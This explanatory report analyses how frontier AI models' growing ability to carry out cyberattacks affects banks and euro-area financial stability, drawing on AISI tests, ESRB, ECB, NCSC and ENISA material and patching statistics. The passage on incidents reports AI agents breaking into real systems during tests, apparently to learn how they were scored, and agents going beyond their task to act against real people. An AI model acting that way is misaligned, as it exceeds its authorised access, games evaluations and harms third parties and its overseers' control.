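The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model has to break into a single system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

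A real attacker has to combine many such skills, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

Models from late 2025 completed an average of 34% of the test, or about 11 steps, according to ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

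With only ten attempts each, a gap between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer Mythos also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That network includes industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

Breaking into a bank would be harder than completing The Last Ones, where the attacker starts with access to the network and the designers have put in vulnerabilities that lead all the way to the goal. Nobody monitors the simulated network, and AISI does not penalise actions that would set off alarms. At a bank, security staff monitor the network day and night, and software raises an alarm when, for example, an employee's account suddenly tries to open hundreds of machines. The staff can then lock the account or disconnect the machines. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks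 on its own, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In another respect, the test understated what the models could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably get further.

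AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not measure by how much, because both models solved nearly all its longest tasks and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

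By then AISI needed a harder test. On 1 December it published results for "Zero Energy", the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no route that the designers planted for the attacker, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems and received no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported the times and costs, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the number of runs for the newest model:

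| OpenAI model | Solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | In every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | In all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline are well below the median, and presumably refer to the fastest run.

To get through, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the network's security design. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

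Zero Energy addresses part of the objection to the earlier tests because its machines had automated protection, but it still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated systems that many organisations still run. Some of these differences would make a bank harder to attack, but outdated systems would make it easier.

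### Attacks on real organisations

Until the autumn, authorities saw many more vulnerabilities but not many more attacks. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. Presenting the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, its head, Richard Horne, said that the project behind the Linux operating system had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its core in a month. Experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

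Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. This does not contradict what Horne had presented, because if gangs that were already attacking companies start to use AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even when the total hardly changes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) includes no figures from the NCSC, so it is hard to say how large the rise was.

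The attackers were using software that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. Developers had made these tools for authorised security tests. The most prominent in November was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

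These attacks do not resemble what Mythos did in Anthropic's tests. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers were running the tools with cheap, freely available models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be harder to spot. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. It could find within minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that a human attacker might have overlooked for years.

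Organisations in several sectors reported such incidents to the NCSC, but its warning, as Martin described it, did not name a bank or any other financial firm, so it does not show whether AI-assisted attackers had broken into a euro-area bank. The public might not hear of such a case for several reasons. A bank may prefer not to disclose an attack. It must report major technology incidents to its supervisor under DORA, but the supervisor need not publish them. Traces left in a bank's systems may also not reveal whether a person or a model gave the commands.

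The ESRB acknowledged in July that there were limited data on how people were using frontier models in practice. Its report includes a hypothetical scenario, written for discussion, in which criminals use such models to attack smaller banks and crypto firms, and authorities have to wind up one of the banks. The ESRB did not estimate how likely the scenario was.

AI models have also broken into real systems by accident during tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The research organisation METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

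Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI also had an incident, in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

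These incidents show that models can get into real systems as well as simulated ones, and that developers do not always keep their models under control. They are poor evidence of what criminals are doing, because no criminal was involved.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and open-source developers responsible for widely used software. This let them search for vulnerabilities and repair them before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought the transition might be "tumultuous".

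OpenAI gave more people access, in stages, through a programme called Daybreak. It includes the customer checks described above, which OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Cyber. Security teams could apply to use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, while OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group of defenders who faced stricter checks. Even vetted customers could not get GPT-5.5's help with stealing passwords or spreading malicious software. OpenAI has since divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, for qualified companies and security practitioners.

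A bank outside these programmes still benefits from them to some extent. If the maker of its payment software has access, finds a vulnerability and issues a patch, every bank that uses the software can install the patch. But most large banks also run software they wrote themselves, sometimes decades ago. To search that software for vulnerabilities, a bank needs a capable model of its own or a supplier that has one.

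### When European banks got access, and lost it

According to the ESRB, both companies at first gave access mainly to American institutions, then to institutions in a few other countries outside the EU. Institutions in some EU countries gained access later, probably between April and early June, while those in other member states still had none. The ESRB did not name the institutions or give dates, so it is unclear which euro-area banks had used the models by the time Buch wrote to them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's limits on access had caused unease in European finance, and that the French company Mistral was in talks to sell European banks its own tool for finding vulnerabilities.

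Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Epoch AI judged it a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). It used export controls, which normally keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The ESRB described the order as limiting access to US nationals, but Anthropic complied by suspending the models for all its customers, so American banks lost them too.

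Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. Yet the ESRB's July report describes Project Glasswing as "effectively halted" and access for EU institutions as revoked. The text was probably written before the restoration, since the ESRB's board adopted the accompanying warning on 25 June. Anyone reading the report on the day of Buch's letter would have thought the order still shut European banks out, although it was no longer keeping the models off the market. The restoration did not by itself guarantee any particular European bank a place in Glasswing.

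The ESRB's broader point, that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models, still held in December. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the result as a licensing system in practice. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). European banks therefore had little basis for predicting when they could use the next model. The ESRB also treats this dependence as a risk to the financial system.

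By December, the spring restrictions mattered less for models already on the market. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy every time, was available to the public. However, AISI had tested the model with its safeguards against cyberattacks disabled, and ordinary customers get it with those safeguards on. A bank that wants to test its own defences with such a model may still need special permission from the developer.

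### Models that anyone can download

These restrictions work only if the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it, block a user or withdraw it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied when AISI asked again.

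The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was not as good at long attacks, and on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. But an attacker who can try thousands of companies does not need a high success rate.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and, in the first half of 2027, would match the models that solved Zero Energy. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, both attackers and the banks that were waiting for admission to a restricted programme will be able to download a comparable model.

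## Why does faster discovery of vulnerabilities favour attackers over banks?

Faster discovery favours attackers because they can exploit a new vulnerability within hours, while a bank may need days or weeks to patch it. AI has sped up the attackers' work more than the banks'. The ESRB expects attackers to keep the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain it in the long run. In 2026, attackers exploited more vulnerabilities than the year before, but the number that software makers disclosed grew much faster.

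### How banks lost their head start

Banks have long assumed that they will have time to prepare between the discovery of a vulnerability and the first attack. Part of that time comes from the 90 days that researchers customarily give a software maker before they publish a vulnerability. This delay protects banks only as long as nobody else finds the same vulnerability in the meantime. A second discovery used to be fairly unlikely, because such discoveries were rare and took specialists a lot of work, but it becomes more likely when thousands of people can have similar models search the same code.

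Banks also gained time because attackers had to turn a published vulnerability into a working exploit before they could use it. The ESRB notes that the public often learns only of a theoretical attack or a proof of concept, which demonstrates the weakness but cannot yet break into a particular company. Frontier models have cut the time needed to develop a working exploit from these to minutes or hours. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, cites industry research according to which attackers can weaponise a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure.

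Attackers can learn about a vulnerability from the patch itself, as in the earlier login example. Comparing a program before and after a patch, which specialists call patch diffing, used to take skill and patience, but the ESRB considers even current models consistently able to do it very quickly. The maker can't prevent this by keeping quiet about what the patch does, since every customer receives the changed code. Holding the patch back is also risky, because someone else may find the vulnerability.

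Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find one from a rough idea of the problem, well before the public patch. Open-source projects often tell only a few people about a new vulnerability while they prepare a patch. If a rumour is enough for an AI agent to work from, one careless remark could let attackers find the exploit before the patch is ready.

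Suppose, for example, that a bank takes ten days to test and install a patch, and attackers take 21 days to build an exploit. The bank finishes with 11 days to spare. If attackers need only one day, the bank is exposed for nine days, even though it works as fast as before. Cutting its patching time to five days would still leave it exposed for four. The ESRB uses the term "unpatchable time windows" for cases where a bank would have to install a patch faster than an attacker can reverse-engineer it.

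The bank used to be safe during these nine days, but now it depends on its other defences or on luck. An attack is still not certain, because someone has to pick this bank, reach the vulnerable machine and get past those defences.

### When too many vulnerabilities are critical

A large bank can't install every patch on the day it appears, so it ranks vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood and impact. Severity is what an attacker could do with the vulnerability, from crashing a program to taking over the machine. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit it, which is higher if an exploit already exists or if anyone on the internet can reach the machine. Impact is the harm the bank would suffer. For example, a vulnerability that gives an attacker full control of a server is severe, but the bank can leave it until the next routine update if the server only hosts the canteen menu and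 connects to nothing important. If the same vulnerability is in the payment system, the bank patches it first.

This works as long as few vulnerabilities belong at the front. Ranking takes time, because staff have to judge each vulnerability against the systems it affects and consider whether the patch could disrupt them. If one assessment takes two hours, 30 a week keep fewer than two people busy, while 120 a week keep six people busy. Testing the patches is more work still. Suppose the bank can test 40 critical patches a week (these figures are invented too):

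| Critical patches arriving per week | Tests per week | Backlog after ten weeks | Wait for a patch that arrives then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 120 | 40 | 800 | 20 weeks |
| 120 | 80 | 400 | 5 weeks |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | None |

When 120 patches arrive each week, the bank falls behind by 80 a week. A patch that joins the end of the queue after ten weeks waits 20 weeks, then takes the usual ten days to test and install, so the bank installs it 150 days after its release. With a queue this long, the attacker's speed hardly matters, because the bank is exposed for 149 days if the exploit took one day to write and for 129 days if it took 21.

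In practice, the bank would rank patches by how critical they are rather than take them in order of arrival. Suppose attackers go on to exploit two of the 120 vulnerabilities that arrive in a week. If the bank ranks both among the 40 it tests first, the delay to the other 80 does little harm. If all 120 look equally critical and the bank picks 40 at random, the chance that it picks both is only 11%. A good ranking can therefore make up for a lot of missing capacity, but a poor one does much more harm when there is a backlog. A ranking mistake that delayed a patch by a few days with 30 arrivals can delay it by months with 120.

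AI also makes it harder to rank vulnerabilities well. Banks postpone fixing less severe ones, but the ESRB warns that models can chain several of them into a serious attack. One might reveal the names of a bank's employees, another might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords, and a third might turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. Someone who assesses these one at a time could reasonably put off fixing all three. Banks could also postpone a fix because the vulnerability was very hard to exploit, but that is a weaker reason when a model can do the difficult work.

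ENISA recommends two tools for choosing what to patch first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a product's maker state whether a vulnerability in a component affects the product, so that customers don't waste time on harmless ones. Both should help, but EPSS forecasts are based on past attacks and may be wrong for a while if AI changes which vulnerabilities attackers choose.

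The backlog example overstates the work of patching, because one patch can fix many vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft delivers all its monthly fixes for Windows in a single package, so installing 1,400 of them takes about as much work as installing 200. The number of vulnerabilities matters more for products that a company patches separately, such as database and email servers. A bank with hundreds of such products, plus its own software, will still have a queue of patches, but it will be much shorter than the list of vulnerabilities.

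### Patching fast or testing fully

A bank that can't test every patch in time has to choose between installing some with little or no testing and leaving known vulnerabilities open. The better choice depends on the system. Suppose fully testing a patch for an internet-facing system would leave the bank exposed for nine days, with a 0.5% chance of an attack that costs €30 million. The expected loss from waiting is €150,000. Installing the patch at once avoids that loss but adds a 1% chance of an outage that costs €2 million, an expected loss of €20,000, so the bank should not wait. For a machine deep inside the network, the chance of an attack might be only 0.01%. The expected loss from waiting would then be €3,000, so the bank should test first.

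Even where speed is the better choice, a bank that installed 120 such patches a week without testing would average more than one outage a week. The outages would also harm customers who could not make payments, and the bank's own costs would not include that harm. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 as an example of what a failure in widely used software can do. A security company's faulty update, not an attack, crashed Windows computers around the world and by some estimates cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

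Switching a system off is sometimes the safest option, but a bank can't do without its payment system for a few days, as an IT department can with a program for managing computers remotely. In November 2026 a researcher disclosed more than 30 serious vulnerabilities in one such program, N-central. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reported that its maker, N-able, took the versions it ran for customers offline and told other customers to turn off their servers. Someone was already scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, but N-able had no evidence of a successful attack.

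Banks can sometimes avoid the choice by protecting a system temporarily. In the login example, a filter in front of the payment program could reject any user name of more than 255 characters. The vulnerability would remain, but nobody could reach it from the internet while the bank tested the patch. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, calls this virtual patching in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* and says shared security services can apply it within hours. It also recommends restricting access or separating parts of the network until a patch is ready. These measures work best when defenders know exactly how the attack works, and a filter can also block legitimate customers.

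The ESRB describes a similar choice once an attacker is inside a bank's systems. Automatically disconnecting every suspicious machine can stop a service customers need because of a false alarm, but having a person check first gives the attacker more time. ENISA cites a median of 72 minutes between an attacker's first access and the theft of data, so a check that takes half a day would often finish too late to prevent it.

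### What slows banks but not attackers

Attackers can tolerate more errors than banks can. An exploit that fails on nine machines out of ten still gets an attacker into the tenth, but a patch that crashed one machine in ten would be a disaster for a bank. CERT-EU makes the same point about AI tools, which sometimes report vulnerabilities that do not exist, misjudge their severity or write patches that cause new problems. A defender has to check every report and repair each real vulnerability correctly, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

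Banks also have to follow procedures before they change a system. In many companies, a change advisory board of managers and specialists has to approve the change. ENISA calls the resulting delay the "Authority Gap", because no such board can meet and decide in the few minutes that an automated attack may take. The ESRB adds that financial regulation requires structured testing, validation and risk assessment. These controls prevent mistakes that could, for example, halt salary payments, so abolishing them would create a different risk. A bank can, however, agree in advance which kinds of patch its staff may install without a meeting.

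Uptime requirements add to the delay. Suppose a bank may interrupt its payment system only between two and six on Sunday mornings. It then can't install a patch released on a Monday for almost a week, even if testing takes only an hour. Attackers can work on an exploit throughout that week and use it at any time.

Old systems are harder to protect because their designers often did not anticipate today's attacks and their makers may have stopped issuing patches. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that AI would expose obsolete technology that its owners can no longer update, according to Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026). ENISA is less pessimistic about old systems, since a bank can separate them from the rest of its network, monitor them closely and replace them in stages. AI can also help programmers understand old code whose authors have retired.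 However, replacing a system that records every customer's account can take years, and attackers can exploit its weaknesses in the meantime.

Banks depend on others to fix much of the software they use. Third-party providers may be slow to adopt AI for writing patches, and many open-source programs rely on a few volunteers. CERT-EU reports that the project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. HackerOne, a company that handles such reports, suspended new submissions to one of its programmes in April. Many of the early reports were worthless, but the industry has told ENISA that their quality has since improved considerably. This leaves volunteers with even more genuine vulnerabilities to repair.

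The cost of AI models may also handicap banks. ECB staff argued in November that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on their use and decide more slowly because of regulation. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports that they expected this to put defenders at a disadvantage at least in the near term. Their argument about costs is stronger than their data on attacks, because the database they used covers publicly reported attacks that are political or involve critical infrastructure and omits many ransomware attacks, which are a major danger to banks.

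### Why small banks have it harder

Some costs of defence are nearly the same for every bank, and the ESRB lists staff, security tool licences and dealings with supervisors among them. Suppose basic protection costs €2 million a year, which is 4% of revenue for a bank that takes in €50 million. A bank with €5 billion of revenue could spend 20 times as much, €40 million, and still use only 0.8% of its revenue. It could employ specialists around the clock, while the small bank might have one expert and no cover when that person is on holiday.

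Small banks also find it harder to hire those experts. ENISA expects larger organisations to build dependable patching routines sooner, and smaller ones to struggle with a lack of money, skills and attention to security. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a summary of how financial firms were using and preparing for the new models, so that small and medium-sized firms could learn from the others.

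A small bank has fewer systems to patch, and it often buys its main software from a provider that serves many banks. If that provider has a good security team, the small bank gets protection it could not afford alone, though it then depends on how quickly the provider patches. The ESRB suggests that banks could extend their existing joint security projects to frontier models, which would spread the fixed costs. It regards the problem as one for larger banks too, because in a connected system what its formal warning calls "the weakest link of the chain" may affect everyone.

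### The case for the defenders

Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages over attackers. A bank can give a model its programs' source code, which an attacker usually lacks. The bank also knows how its machines are connected and can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU built a system from publicly available models in which several AI agents search a program for vulnerabilities, try to exploit them and write patches for people to review. The agents consistently found real vulnerabilities in the kinds of programs organisations use every day. CERT-EU warned that any well-funded attacker could build something similar.

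CERT-EU is optimistic about the long run because it thinks vulnerabilities can run out. Software makers neglected security for decades because searching for mistakes was expensive and customers bore most of the damage. The vulnerabilities models are finding now were there all along, and each one a maker repairs is "a door permanently closed". Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research unit, expect the surge of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

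The amount of old code is limited, but programmers write new code every day, and a stronger model may find mistakes that its predecessor missed. The number of open vulnerabilities will fall only if software makers repair them faster than they add new ones. CERT-EU therefore wants makers to search their software with AI before releasing it, when repairs cost far less. Any repair issued after release still protects only the customers who install it.

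The NCSC also expects fixing software to be painful in the coming years. On 1 May its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers hidden vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Whitehouse expects a "forced correction" of technical debt, Computer Weekly reports, meaning the shortcuts and neglected repairs that have accumulated in all kinds of software.

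Other NCSC officials have stressed the opportunity. Paul Chichester, its director of operations, said in June that the UK government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*). Horne thought tools like Mythos could be a "net positive" for defence if their makers secured them, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate their response. It refers to helping organisations "retain a defender advantage", which assumes that they already have one.

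The trial described in the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* suggests that finding vulnerabilities is easier than fixing them. AI also showed promise in later steps, but ranking vulnerabilities, reviewing them and writing patches all had to fit together without overwhelming the people involved. The ESRB worries about the same bottleneck.

Banco de España was more cautious than either side. It wrote in the spring that the balance between attack and defence "remains uncertain", found no evidence of an immediate threat to the financial system and advised against alarmist interpretations. At the time, it had little information beyond Anthropic's announcements about Mythos. Much more data appeared over the following months.

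### What happened in 2026

The patch wave arrived in the summer. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarised in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). One company told ENISA that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025, close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then about 500 a day once it used frontier AI tools.

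Microsoft used to patch about 100 vulnerabilities a month, but it patched more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

Attacks grew much less. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which means that the monthly average rose by about two thirds. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Cisco Talos found that additions to it had risen 37% in a year while published vulnerabilities had risen 105%. KBY Technologies' own count of Microsoft's data gives an even wider gap:

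| Microsoft vulnerabilities, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1,178 | 5,552 |
| Rated critical | 149 | 628 |
| Marked as exploited | 23 | 21 |

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has therefore fallen, which helps a bank that can recognise the dangerous ones. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities matters more to a bank than the share, and that number rose in both the Google and CISA figures. The most recent counts may rise further, because most of Microsoft's 2026 vulnerabilities became public after June and investigators sometimes discover an attack months after it happened.

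VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* offers the best evidence that defenders are ahead in finding vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks, found signs of exploitation for only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find vulnerabilities before the software's makers did.

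That conclusion is reasonable, but the 1.3% figure is weak evidence of how attackers use AI. Criminals do not report the vulnerabilities they find, so a list of AI discoveries consists mostly of those made by defenders. The share was also close to the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities published in that period. Attackers can also use AI to exploit vulnerabilities that people found, and Google's researchers thought this might be happening. They attributed the rise in exploitation to fast attacks on selected high-risk vulnerabilities rather than to a surge in zero-days, and suggested that attackers may find it more efficient to have AI analyse patches and published proofs of concept than to search for new vulnerabilities. If so, the ESRB was right to worry that attackers could use patches as guides.

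It is harder to say how fast attackers have become. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives the most alarming figure, an estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability of minus seven days, down from 63 days in 2018, according to CERT-EU. A negative time means that attackers exploited the vulnerability before a patch was released. The mean does not show that most exploitation happens before a patch exists, although CERT-EU concluded that it "typically" does. If attackers exploited three vulnerabilities, one 61 days before its patch and the others 10 and 30 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days even though two of the three attacks came after the patch.

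VulnCheck's figures suggest that most known exploitation comes after a vulnerability is published. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers thus relied somewhat less on unpublished vulnerabilities and exploited published ones sooner.

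Banks cannot rely on patching alone, even though the median time to known exploitation was 80 days. CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days, so a bank that kept to it would have patched the median vulnerability in time. But half of the exploited vulnerabilities were attacked within 80 days, and almost a quarter were attacked too early for any patching routine to prevent it. Faster patching can help with the rest of that half, but for the earliest attacks a bank has to notice the intruder and limit the damage.

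## How could cyberattacks on banks grow into a financial crisis?

A cyberattack could cause a financial crisis if it shut down many banks at once, or a payment system that nobody can quickly replace, for long enough that people began to doubt their money was safe. This has never happened in the euro area. The ESRB believes that AI has made it more likely but has not estimated the probability. Much of the evidence on how the disruption would spread comes from accidents rather than attacks.

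### Many separate attacks, or one shock

The ESRB calls a risk "systematic" when attackers hit many financial institutions independently. For example, forty banks might each lose money to a different gang over a year. Each bank would repair its systems, and its customers would hardly notice the attacks on the others. The ESRB calls a risk "systemic" when the attacks together do enough harm to impair the financial system itself. That could happen if all forty banks stopped operating on the same morning and companies across the euro area could not pay their staff.

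Separate attacks can also become a systemic problem if they are frequent enough to overlap. Take a country with 100 banks, each of which has a 1% chance of being out of action on any given day. This is far too high for real banks, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the banks fail independently, one of them is down on an average day, and ten or more are almost never down together. There are two ways to change that:

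| | Chance that a given bank is down today | Ten or more banks down on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | Once in 36,000 years |
| Independent failures, three times as frequent | 3% | Once in 3 years |
| As in the first row, but 30 banks share a supplier that fails one day in 1,000 | 1.1% for the supplier's customers | Once in 3 years |

Tripling each bank's risk makes a day when ten banks are stopped more than 10,000 times as likely. The shared supplier does about as much damage to the system, although it barely changes the risk to any one bank that uses it. A bank that considered only its own risk would therefore have little reason to leave that supplier.

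The damage from a cyberattack depends on which institutions it stops, for how long, and what other banks and their customers do in the meantime. An attack that stops ten banks may not cause a crisis if they are small and reopen the next day, because most people can wait or pay with a card from another bank.

### Suppliers that many banks share

Competing banks often run the same operating systems, security programs and open-source components, and rent computers from the same cloud companies. If an attacker finds a vulnerability in one of these, the number of banks in danger depends on the supplier's market share. These shared dependencies can be hard to see. Two banks may choose different payment software to avoid a common weakness, but both programs may run in the same data centre. DORA requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts, but the ESRB warns that the register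 may miss suppliers further down the chain, and that some financial institutions do not have to keep one.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 is the best-known case of one supplier's failure spreading. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside Windows to watch for intruders, and a mistake there can crash the whole machine. The company sent the update to customers around the world at once and withdrew it little more than an hour later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them one by one, because withdrawing the update did not restart them. Banks with little else in common had trouble on the same day because they used the same security program.

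Even so, the CrowdStrike outage did not become a financial crisis. The main payment systems kept working, CrowdStrike identified the mistake within hours, and banks had no reason to think that anyone had altered their data. An attacker who also used a software update would try to disrupt payments, hide the cause and make banks doubt their data. The NotPetya attackers used this method in 2017, when they hid destructive code in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. The code spread through company networks to firms in other countries, including the shipping company Maersk, and made the data on infected machines unreadable. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that the ECB counts NotPetya among the few real examples of a major cyber crisis.

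### What the ECB found in November

The ECB's fullest analysis of these dangers is *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus and colleagues, 2026), which the ECB published on 16 November, ahead of the rest of the *Financial Stability Review*. It draws on test results and prices for AI models, a public database of cyberattacks, and the reports banks must file under DORA about major technology incidents.

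The DORA reports cover the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Around one in five incidents at euro-area banks originated with a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most of these incidents had limited impact. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in euro-area banking.

The one-in-five figure is a share of incidents, so it can be low even if the damage is large. A faulty software update at one bank normally stops only that bank, while a failure at a large cloud company could stop dozens. The figure also doesn't show how concentrated the suppliers are. It would be the same whether twenty banks each had trouble with a different small supplier or all twenty had trouble with the same one.

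Gardó and colleagues also looked at who can get capable models. Four months after Mythos's release in April, Chinese models matched it on simpler cybersecurity tests, EconoTimes reported, but only the most advanced models could handle the harder ones. US models generally led, Chinese models tended to catch up within months, and European models progressed more slowly. Restricting a new model therefore gives financial institutions a few months to prepare for simpler attacks and perhaps longer for difficult ones.

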